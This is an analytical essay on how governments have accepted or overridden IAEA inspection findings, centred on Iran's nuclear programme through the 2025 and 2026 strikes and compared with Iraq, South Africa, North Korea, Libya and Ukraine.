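Trump announced on the night of the American strikes that they had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. Within days, reporters obtained a preliminary assessment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the attack had set Iran back by only months. Grossi told CBS News that the damage was "severe" but not "total" (The Week, 2025), and that Iran could have "a few cascades of centrifuges spinning" again in a matter of months (Michigan Public, 2025). A cascade is a group of linked centrifuges, each of which enriches the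 uranium a little further.

The White House had accepted the IAEA's count of Iran's uranium before the strikes, but it dismissed the IAEA's view of what the strikes achieved. Trump threatened to sue news organisations that cited the Defense Intelligence Agency. Yet he and Grossi disagreed less than the word "obliterated" suggests. Trump told Fox News that the attack had ended Iran's nuclear ambitions "for a period of time". Grossi could have accepted that while disputing the length of the period. Even if the strikes had destroyed three plants, Iran could still set up a few cascades somewhere else.

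Grossi's estimate of "months" was not an inspection finding either, but an informed guess about surviving equipment. His staff knew the plants well, but they had not been inside the bombed halls and did not know how many centrifuges Iran had stored elsewhere. Asked again in May 2026, Grossi told the Milken Institute (2026), "Obliteration or not, I don't know, but there was a lot of damage."

The more important uncertainty was whether Iran had moved any of its 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran had told the agency on the first day of the war that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Trump dismissed suggestions that it had moved any. Inspectors could have settled the question by looking, but they had stopped work when the attacks began.

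### From Cairo back to Vienna

Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. Any inspection now needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The last inspectors left the country that week. A few returned in late August, and by November they had visited many of the plants that the bombing had not hit, according to a speech by Grossi (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to Fordow, Natanz or the damaged parts of Isfahan.

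Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had until October 2025 to use "snapback", a provision of the 2015 deal that let any remaining party restore the old UN sanctions by accusing Iran of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block snapback. The E3's *Letter from the representatives of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2025), sent on 9 June, set out their case and relied heavily on the IAEA's reports. The three governments began the process on 28 August, after offering to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

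With the deadline for renewed sanctions approaching, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo on 9 September and agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Araghchi warned that Iran would treat the agreement as void if the sanctions came back. The Europeans judged that a procedure without dates was not enough, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

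To Iran, this meant that cooperation had earned it nothing, while waiting would have required the Europeans to give up their last means of pressure in exchange for a promise. Both positions were defensible, and the inspectors lost access as a result of the dispute.

In October Grossi told the Swiss newspaper Le Temps that Iran had enough uranium for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further, but that the agency had no evidence Iran was seeking one, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025). He had said much the same in June, but the statement was now less informative because his inspectors had not seen the most dangerous material for four months. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that it was overdue to check Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it is supposed to do every month under its own standards.

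On 20 November the Board called on Iran to report without delay on that uranium and the bombed plants. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 12 abstained, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. The split was the same as a year earlier, before the assessment, the non-compliance finding and the war.

The request was reasonable, and Iran was still legally required to answer it. But one of its sponsors had bombed the plants, and an Iranian official who disclosed where the uranium was might have been identifying targets for the next attack. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, ending the agreed process for restoring safeguards at the sites that Israel and the United States had attacked (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

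## What part did the findings play in the 2026 war?

On 27 February 2026 Grossi sent governments his quarterly report on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked the country the next day and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. As in March 2003, governments went to war just after hearing from the inspectors, but this time the inspectors' findings were much more worrying.

### What inspectors could still see

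Iran had let inspectors into some of its nuclear facilities. It had declared 22 to the IAEA, and 13 of them had escaped the bombing of June 2025. By mid-February inspectors had visited 12 of those 13 at least once, and the other was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran had kept them out of the eight facilities that the bombing had damaged, and out of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had declared the day before Israel's first attack. The IAEA did not know exactly where this plant was, and offered to begin by examining its design papers at an office in Tehran.

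Inspectors could not enter the sites that mattered most, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA still put the 60% stock at 440.9 kg, but that was an estimate for 13 June 2025, and the agency could no longer say how much there was or where it was. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels and some activity at Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors could not tell what anyone was doing there. When they asked to enter the tunnels, Iran replied that expecting normal safeguards was "untenable" in the circumstances.

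In May 2025 Grossi wrote that the IAEA had no credible indications of a current, structured weapons programme in Iran. He did not repeat this in his February 2026 report. The Board had not asked him to, since its November 2025 resolution requested information about uranium and centrifuges, and he explained why he could not provide it. But an official who read only the February report would have learned that nobody could account for Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, and would not have learned of the May finding. The report was confidential until 4 March, although ThePrint described it on the day it was issued and added that the agency and Western powers believed most of the 60% uranium was still intact.

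Grossi was also closer to the diplomacy than ElBaradei had been in 2003. He attended the indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification, and technical discussions were due in Vienna in the week of 2 March. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) cites an official familiar with the talks as saying that Iran was offering to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, thought a deal was "within our reach". Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the way Iran was negotiating.

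### The case for attacking

In a video on 28 February, Trump said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, that it had refused to give up its nuclear ambitions, and that it had "attempted to rebuild" its programme since the strikes of June 2025. He also said Iran was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (FactCheck.org, 2026) examines these and other official claims. A week before the attack, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had said that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material. On 3 March, Trump said that without the attack "you would have had a nuclear war".

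Other American officials put more weight on conventional weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield for nuclear blackmail. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that within a year or 18 months Iran would have so many that nobody could act against it. He also said that the administration knew Israel was about to strike and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, so the United States struck first. On 15 February, Netanyahu had said that any deal had to dismantle Iran's enrichment programme, send its enriched uranium abroad, allow inspections without notice and limit its missiles.

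These points together make an argument for prevention. Iran knew how to enrich uranium, had enough 60% material for about ten bombs and would not let anyone check where that material was. An unnamed American official said Iran could also make 100 missiles a month. If Iran would soon be able to deter any attack, a government that waited for proof of a weapons programme might be too late to stop it. The argument does not depend on Iran having started to build a bomb, and the February report gave the argument some support.

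In the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), Kelsey Davenport answered no. She pointed out that neither Trump nor Netanyahu had presented evidence of weapons work. The June 2025 strikes had probably left Natanz and Fordow unable to enrich uranium, so Iran would have needed longer to make a bomb than before. She also quoted an American official who told reporters on the day of the attack that "in the short term" the threat came from Iran's conventional missiles. This suggests that Trump's own officials did not believe there was an imminent nuclear threat.

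Witkoff's estimate of a week was also hard to reconcile with Trump's repeated claim that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Iran would have needed roughly that long when it had thousands of centrifuges running. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told FactCheck.org that Iran might still have a few centrifuges at an undisclosed site, but that they would take months to do the same work.

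Davenport overstated one point when she wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" that Iran was trying to recover its 60% uranium. The IAEA had just reported regular traffic at the tunnels where Iran had stored it. The vehicles might have belonged to guards or repair crews, so the traffic is weak evidence of a recovery effort, but it was why the inspectors had asked to go in. ElBaradei's "no evidence" sentence of November 2003 had caused the same trouble.

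Her objection to the method is harder to answer. She cited CNN's account of a briefing at which General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, told members of Congress that the Isfahan stores were too deep for even the largest American bunker-busting bomb. American forces had therefore aimed at the tunnel entrances in 2025. A government that feared the missing uranium could not end that fear with air strikes. It needed people on the ground to find the material, and Iran's offer included monitoring.

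### What Grossi said once the war had begun

On 2 March, Grossi told reporters that "we don't see a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran. The next day CNN asked him whether Iran had been days or weeks from building a bomb, and he said no. In his statement to the Board, published by the IAEA (2026), he stressed that inspectors had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months, so the agency could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of the material at the bombed plants. He also called for a return to negotiations, which he described as the only way to be sure in the long term that Iran would not acquire nuclear weapons.

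Opponents of the war welcomed the remark about a structured programme, but it was weaker evidence than ElBaradei's similar statement in 2003. Suppose an official had thought there was a 30% chance that Iran was secretly working on a weapon. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting the work, finding nothing would lower the official's estimate to about 4%. If they had only a 20% chance, because Iran had shut them out of the main sites, the estimate would still be about 26%. These numbers are illustrative, and the inspectors' chances depended on what they were looking for. Satellites would probably have shown Iran rebuilding Natanz, but they could not have shown a small team designing a warhead.

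Grossi could not be sure what the attackers had hit. Arab News' *No sign Iran’s nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026) reports that he told the Board on 2 March he had no indication of damage to any nuclear facility, moments before Iran's envoy said one had been targeted. A day later, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. That damage may have occurred after Grossi spoke, so it is unclear whether he or the envoy was right.

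### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

| | Iraq, March 2003 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every site inspectors asked to enter | Nearly all the unbombed plants, none of the bombed ones |
| Uranium | Under seal, with no discrepancy and none of it highly enriched | 440.9 kg at 60%, which nobody had checked for eight months |
| The IAEA's latest conclusion | No evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme | Unable to verify the stockpile or say whether enrichment had stopped |
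| What its head wanted | A few more months | Access to the bombed plants and a negotiated settlement |
| The attackers' nuclear claims | Specific, about aluminium tubes and African uranium | General, about rebuilding and ambitions |

The differences between Iraq and Iran favour the governments that attacked Iran. Iraq had no highly enriched uranium and no working plant to make any, whereas Iran had produced a large stock and then refused to let anyone see it. In 2003 Cheney had to argue that ElBaradei was wrong, but in 2026 a government could worry about Iran without distrusting the IAEA, because the agency was worried too.

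The wars were more alike in how governments dealt with their uncertainty. In both cases they had a way to reduce it without fighting, through inspections in Iraq and talks about inspections in Iran, but the attack cut those efforts short. The case for waiting was stronger in Iraq, because inspectors were already at work and ElBaradei had asked for a limited time. Nobody knew how long the talks with Iran would last or whether Tehran would keep its word. But the next meeting was days away, and nobody had checked the uranium for eight months, so it is hard to see what harm another week would have done.

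American officials had also given inspectors more to check in 2003, such as Powell's argument about the tubes. When Trump said that Iran was rebuilding its programme, he named no building, purchase or document that Grossi could have checked. He may have had secret intelligence, but even if he had passed on an address, Iran might well have refused to let inspectors in.

Washington and Israel therefore overrode the IAEA only in part. They acted despite its repeated statements that it saw no structured weapons programme, but they argued mainly about what Iran might do later, and the agency could not rule that out. The findings were also compatible with more than one policy. Britain, France and Germany had used the same body of evidence to restore UN sanctions, yet they told the Board in March that they had not taken part in the strikes and had always wanted a diplomatic solution (E3, *Implementation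 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

### Three weeks of a deal

Inspectors stopped work in Iran when the attack began. By early June they had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, where they spent three days, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency had lost access to nine facilities it could visit between the two wars, including a research reactor in Tehran that runs on 20% enriched fuel.

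On 10 June the Board passed another resolution (IAEA, 2026), which opened by commending the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts". According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian text of Grossi's later report, the Board repeated that Iran was non-compliant, told it to provide full information about its nuclear material without delay, and warned that the Board was ready to decide on a report to the Security Council.

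Diplomacy briefly got ahead of the Board when Trump and Pezeshkian signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding on 17 June. They agreed that a final settlement would decide what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, and that one method would be to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. To supervise this properly, inspectors would first have had to locate and measure the material, which Grossi had been asking to do for a year.

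Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that the IAEA chief expected inspections to go ahead and was working on the practical arrangements. Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026) reported that he dismissed the continuing tension as a "war of words".

Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Eleven days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The IAEA repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran reactor and a nearby laboratory, but Iran did not let it into either. Tabnak's text records no inspection of the enriched uranium under the memorandum, so the memorandum's inspection terms lapsed before they could produce a finding.

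### The referral

On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. That was four more votes in favour than in November 2025, although some of the increase may come from the Board's yearly turnover. The Board again said it supported a diplomatic solution.

The referral was easy to mistake for a finding about weapons. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that neither the Board nor the General Conference has agreed on a definition of non-compliance. This lets the Board deal with unusual cases, but it also makes findings of non-compliance easy to misrepresent. In Iran's case, the Board meant that Tehran had not explained the undeclared uranium or accounted for the declared uranium, and it had not found that Iran was making a bomb.

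The referral also gave Iran little new reason to comply. The old UN sanctions had returned a year earlier, Russia and China could veto new ones, and the United States and Israel had already bombed the plants in question. The 2006 referral, by contrast, carried the threat of penalties Iran had not yet suffered.

Iran rejected demands for routine inspections the same day. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gave the government's view that expecting normal safeguards under continuous aggression was "irrational". Iran sent the IAEA a longer note on 1 October. Grossi replied that the recent resolutions concerned undeclared material his inspectors had identified since 2020, not the issues covered in 2015. This is a good answer to Iran's old complaint that the Board had already closed the file, because nobody had raised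 the newer questions at that point.

### The report of 13 November

Grossi stated the no-assurance finding even more plainly in his next report. He wrote that because Iran had not cooperated, the agency could not rule out that some of the declared material had been diverted from peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Tabnak correctly told its Iranian readers that this did not prove Iran had diverted any.

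The unverified stock was also larger than the usual headline figure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium that the IAEA could not locate, in addition to the 440.9 kg at 60%. Iran could enrich this material further if it had enough centrifuges. In Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats said they believed the uninspected enrichment plant was in the tunnels at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown.

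Two weeks earlier, Grossi had been more reassuring, telling the Security Council that there was no evidence Iran had repaired its bombed facilities. The Free Press Journal reported this under a stronger headline, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Grossi could not confirm the headline's claim, because his inspectors had not entered any of those sites since the bombing.

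Newspapers also disagreed about Bushehr, the one place inspectors could visit. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* mentions only a visit in September. Asharq Al-Awsat reports two visits in three months, and quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman saying on 9 November that inspectors had been there "days ago". In Tabnak's text of the report, Grossi records inspections in September and October, which included a physical check of the nuclear material and preparations for moving spent fuel into dry storage in 2027. So the accounts that mention only September are incomplete, and the spokesman was probably describing an October visit as "days ago".

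ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026) makes a more serious mistake when it says that inspectors had access to Bushehr because nobody had attacked it. Iran had notified the IAEA of attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors arrived five weeks after the last notice. Their visit is hard to reconcile with Iran's claim that the war makes normal inspections "materially impracticable".

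### What Iran wants first

Iran has a better argument than physical impossibility, which is that inspections could help an attacker. An attacker would learn nothing new from an inspector's visit to the Bushehr reactor, because everyone knows where it is. But the Board, which includes the United States, had asked Grossi to report the uranium's "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels", and an air force would want the same information. In an interview reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the request to inspect bombed sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence of that motive, though a published inspection report would reveal how well they had worked whatever the agency intended.

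Iran also told the IAEA in a letter of 3 November that Trump was still openly threatening to strike its nuclear facilities. Israel and the United States had already attacked twice during negotiations, each time days before the next planned meeting. Grossi has maintained throughout that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement, and in October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", in the words of Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He is right about the law, and if a threat were enough to suspend inspections, many countries could claim to be threatened.

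Iranian officials have not settled on one condition for inspections. Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) and Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) report different demands by Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the demand | What must come first | Who could provide it |
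|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Letter to the IAEA | An end to threats against Iran | The United States and Israel |
| 26 August | Eslami | An approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime | The IAEA and Iran |
| 15 November | Gharibabadi | A permanent end to the war, on Iran's conditions | Mainly the United States and Israel |
| 29 November | Eslami | Condemnation of the strikes by the IAEA | The IAEA |

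A wartime protocol is the easiest of these to imagine, since Grossi and Araghchi agreed on something close to it in Cairo in 2025. Grossi suggested in October that they revisit that agreement, but on 18 November he told reporters that Iran's focus had shifted from the safety of the damaged sites to a wider political settlement. Qatar was trying to arrange that settlement without the IAEA. Grossi proposed that inspectors return step by step in the meantime and acknowledged that he and Iran disagreed on this. Trump had said a few days earlier that he did not need a deal with Iran to end the war.

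Eslami's latest demand puts Grossi in a difficult position. He has so far avoided condemning the United States or Israel by name. Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد* (2026) notes that he is a candidate for UN Secretary-General, a post for which any permanent member of the Security Council can block him. He has been just as cautious about Russia, so ambition may not explain his silence. Iranian officials can still point out that he needs American consent for the post while he decides how to describe the American bombing.

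## When do governments accept an inspection verdict?

The IAEA draws conclusions about some 190 states every year, and governments dispute very few of them. Iraq and Iran are famous because their cases were disputed, so they make it look as if governments ignore inspectors more often than they do. Counting the undisputed conclusions doesn't by itself correct for this, because they include states that nobody suspected of diverting uranium, such as New Zealand. A fairer comparison is with cases in which somebody seriously suspected a government and had a stake in the answer. South Africa, North Korea, Libya and Ukraine qualify, though they aren't a random sample either, since they also made the news.

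A government can believe an inspection verdict and still base its policy on other things. Much of the confusion about Iraq and Iran comes from treating belief and action as the same thing.

### South Africa: a dismantled arsenal

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and took them apart before telling anyone. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister approved a limited weapons programme in 1974, and the first device was ready in November 1979. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle all six and an unfinished seventh, and melt down the uranium. The last of the uranium went back to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's safeguards agreement came into force.

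The inspectors who arrived that November therefore had to check a stock of uranium rather than an arsenal. All the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must leave in the enriched product or the depleted remainder, apart from what the plant loses or retains. In September 1992 the team found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete, but the figures for two plants did not balance. At the plant that had made the bomb material, the gap could have meant hidden uranium. The team made four more visits and examined thousands of operating records, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to that plant, which reduced the gap to the normal uncertainty of such figures. The team's estimate of how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was also consistent with the declared amount.

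De Klerk revealed the weapons on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine the old programme. A sceptic had several grounds for doubt. The government had finished destroying the programme's documents the day before. It had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices, or of how it dismantled the first weapon. The figures for the second enrichment plant still did not balance when the IAEA reported that September.

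Inspectors in South Africa saw every place they asked to see, including some that the government had not listed. They matched identification numbers on surviving weapon parts against the log books, and they watched workers plug two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. They concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to the weapons programme had been returned and was under safeguards. They found no indication that any sensitive weapon parts remained in usable form.

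No major government objected to the gaps. A decade later, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that South Africa still had not published its uranium figures and that some of its weapons scientists were reportedly working in the Middle East. In 1993, critics complained more about fairness. Down To Earth's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards* (1993) reported that de Klerk's disclosure had strengthened charges that Washington and the agency treated some countries more leniently than others.

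Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, and its inability to document the destruction became part of the case for invading it in 2003. There was a good technical reason to treat Iraq and South Africa differently. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to make, and they could weigh it. They could not do that with Iraq's missing anthrax. But there was also a political reason, since no powerful government wanted a confrontation with South Africa over its old weapons.

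### North Korea: a false declaration

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the radioactive waste. The plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should have compatible isotopes. Inspectors sampled both and found that they did not match. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to a pair of odd gloves in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). There had to be more waste and more plutonium somewhere. The analysis suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

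Satellite photographs suggested where the waste might be. Inspectors had visited one building that their hosts described as a single-storey military store. The photographs, taken during its construction, showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At another site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. Blix explained that inspectors should look for waste because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

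In February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection of both sites, a power the agency had never used at an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea non-compliant and referred it to the Security Council. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against. Libya had undeclared uranium at the time.

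The Council's resolution in May made few demands and passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to The Independent, its drafters left out sanctions and worded it to avoid a Chinese veto. In February, however, China had not asked for a vote when the Board adopted a resolution recording "significant inconsistencies" in North Korea's declaration. China seems to have objected less to the finding than to what other governments might do with it.

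American officials believed the finding too, but postponed acting on it. In October 1994 the United States agreed to supply fuel oil and arrange for two power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium plants. The inspections that might have settled the old discrepancy could wait until the reactors were well advanced. The Americans cared more about preventing the production of new plutonium than about tracing the old plutonium. That was a defensible choice, but it left the IAEA's question unanswered for years.

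### Libya: a quarrel over who should check

Libya announced on 19 December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Its breaches were at least as serious as Iran's. Kerr reported in *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge* that Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, imported uranium hexafluoride without declaring it, and obtained documents on how to design a nuclear weapon.

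Libya admitted most of this, so there was little dispute about its guilt, but the Americans and the IAEA quarrelled over who should confirm that the programme was ending. After a first visit in December, ElBaradei said the weapons effort appeared to have been at an early stage. VOA reported that US officials warned against premature conclusions and planned their own inspections. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) reported that the three governments had met in London without the agency. One source told the paper that countries doing their own verification would be "tampering with the forensics".

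John Bolton led the American side in the talks that settled the matter. Two months earlier, he had found ElBaradei's sentence about Iran impossible to believe. Under the settlement, the IAEA would verify, and the Americans and British would remove the weapons-related equipment. The US government never had to rely on the agency's word alone, because its own experts were handling the centrifuges.

On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya non-compliant, a step it had declined to take against Iran the previous November. The Secretary-General passed the resolution to the Security Council (Annan (2004), in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*). It reported the breach "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting it. The American ambassador then told the Board that the Libyan and Iranian cases were remarkable mainly for their differences (Brill (2004), in *Statement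 by U.S. Ambassador Kenneth C. Brill to the IAEA Board*). The cases did differ in cooperation, since Libya was granting unrestricted access. But the Board could also agree on the finding more easily because it carried no penalty.

Once Muammar Gaddafi agreed to disarm, the United States had a success to protect, whatever his reasons. Flynt Leverett, a former State Department official cited by Kerr, wrote that the United States had offered to lift its sanctions in return for verifiable dismantling. According to Arms Control Today, officials also pointed to the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts as possible causes of his decision.

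They remained patient in 2008, when an IAEA report suggested that Libya had not at first disclosed all of its purchasing, as Arms Control Today's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explained. Libya's late disclosures caused nothing like the alarm of 1995, when Iraq handed over hidden documents and sceptics took them as proof that it was hiding more. In the same month as the report on Libya, ElBaradei told the Board that safeguards there had become routine, and Condoleezza Rice had just become the first US secretary of state to visit Tripoli since 1953.

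### Ukraine: three named sites

In October 2022, eight months after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. President Vladimir Putin urged the IAEA to inspect, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. Ukraine invited inspectors in writing, and within days they visited the three sites Russia had named: a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a mining and processing plant, and a machine-building factory in Dnipro.

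The IAEA (2022) announced that its inspectors had unfettered access and completed everything they had planned. They found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials, though laboratories had yet to analyse their environmental samples. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy welcomed the result. TASS, the Russian state news agency, accurately reported the finding when Grossi repeated it to the Board on 16 November.

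Russia's allegation was unusually easy to check because Russia named specific sites. The inspectors had not ruled out work elsewhere in Ukraine, so people could still believe the allegation, but Russia would then have needed to name a new site. Russia also lost little when inspectors found nothing, because it had already declared other reasons for fighting the war. According to SABC News, some Ukrainian and Western officials suspected that Moscow meant to explode a dirty bomb itself and blame Kyiv. If so, the inspection made it harder to blame Kyiv, but nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

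### Testing four explanations

Whether governments accept an inspection verdict might depend on how much the inspected state cooperates, how strong the physical evidence is, what policy a powerful state has already chosen, or whether rival powers agree.

| Case | Cooperation | Physical evidence | Powerful state's earlier choice | Rival powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1993 | Full access; weapons kept secret until March 1993 | Strong on uranium, patchy on weapon records | None against the finding | No open split | Accepted |
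| North Korea, 1993 | Partial, then refused | Strong that the declaration was wrong, weak on amounts | US response unsettled | China opposed referral | Widely believed, weak response |
| Libya, 2004 | Full after December 2003 | Strong; equipment handed over | US and Britain wanted a settlement | Agreed | Accepted and rewarded |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Full | No sign at three sites; samples pending | Russia already at war | Opposed over the war | Welcomed by Kyiv; war went on |
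| Iraq, 2003 | Full access, poor interviews | Strong against an enrichment plant, weaker on design work | US wanted Saddam gone | Split | Overridden |
| Iran, 2006 | Partial | Strong on undeclared enrichment | US wanted a referral | Russia and China voted for it | Referred, then sanctioned |
| Iran, 2016–18 | Kept the deal's main limits | Strong on declared sites | Trump opposed the deal | Others backed the deal | US left anyway |
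| Iran, 2025 | Withheld answers | Strong on old uranium; no sign of a current weapons programme | Israel preparing to attack | Russia and China opposed the Board's finding | Quoted selectively; attack went ahead |
| Iran, 2026 | Bombed sites closed | Main uranium stock unseen for eight months | US and Israel ready to attack | Split | Partly overridden |

Cooperation helps a state clear itself of suspicion, but it didn't prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003 or the US withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018. Inspectors can confirm a true admission more easily than a true denial. A government that admits to a weapons programme does so against its own interest, and inspectors can count the centrifuges it gives up. South Africa and Libya had something to hand over. Iraq had nothing left, so it could only give inspectors access and wait.

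Whether governments believe an inspection finding depends mostly on the physical evidence. North Korea's mismatched samples were hard to dispute, even for governments that disliked the consequences. But the United States left the Iran deal despite the thorough measurements of 2016 to 2018, so strong evidence does not determine policy.

Agreement among rivals matters most when governments want to act through the Security Council. China's resistance kept sanctions out of the 1993 resolution on North Korea. In 2006, Russia and China both voted to refer Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions later that year. Such agreement restrains a state much less if it is willing to act alone. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal even though Russia, China and the Europeans were all defending it.

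A powerful state's earlier choice fits the outcomes best, but this explanation is circular if the only evidence for that choice is that the state ignored the verdict. The evidence has to come from before the verdict. For Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025, it does. Bush said at Camp David that he saw no need for more evidence, and Netanyahu ordered preparations for an attack, both months before the findings. The evidence for 2026 is more indirect, but the attack came a day after Grossi's report, and an operation of that size takes longer than a day to plan.

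Libya fits the same pattern, since Washington welcomed the verdict partly because it suited a settlement the United States wanted. In the North Korean case, the United States had not yet decided how to respond, and the agency's discovery did much to start the crisis that led to the 1994 agreement. Nine cases cannot prove any of this, particularly when the explanations overlap. A cooperative state also provides better evidence, which a friendly government has less reason to dispute.

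### Why belief may change nothing

A government can have a coherent reason to accept a verdict and carry on regardless. Suppose that acting against a danger costs *C*, and that acting would avert a harm *H* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, then acting is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

If *C* is 5 and *H* is 100, the threshold is 0.05. In the earlier example about Iraq, a search by good inspectors that found nothing lowered the probability of a weapons programme from 0.70 to 0.19. A government with a threshold of 0.05 would want to act at either probability, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would want to act only before the search. So the two governments could agree on every fact in the inspectors' report and still vote differently at the Security Council.

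Inspectors can rarely satisfy a government with a very low threshold. If the government starts with a 0.70 probability that a programme exists, finding nothing would lower that below 0.05 only if the inspectors had about a 98% chance of detecting a programme that existed. If it starts at 0.95, they would need more than 99.7%. No inspectorate could promise that for a small team designing a warhead. The government also has little reason to wait for more inspections, because no result it expects would change its mind. Its impatience can look like contempt for the inspectors even when it thinks they are competent.

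The same reasoning applies to governments that refuse to act on bad news. If China thought that cornering North Korea risked a war or a collapse on its border, *C* may have been larger than *H*. The threshold would then be above 1, which no probability can reach. In that case, China would not have voted for sanctions even if Blix had found the missing plutonium.

The formula also assumes that action will succeed. If an attack has only a one-in-four chance of removing the danger, the expected benefit falls by three quarters and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.20, so a probability of 0.19 falls just short. This matters for Iran in 2026 because American bombs reportedly could not reach the uranium stored in the tunnels at Isfahan, so bombing them would need a stronger justification.

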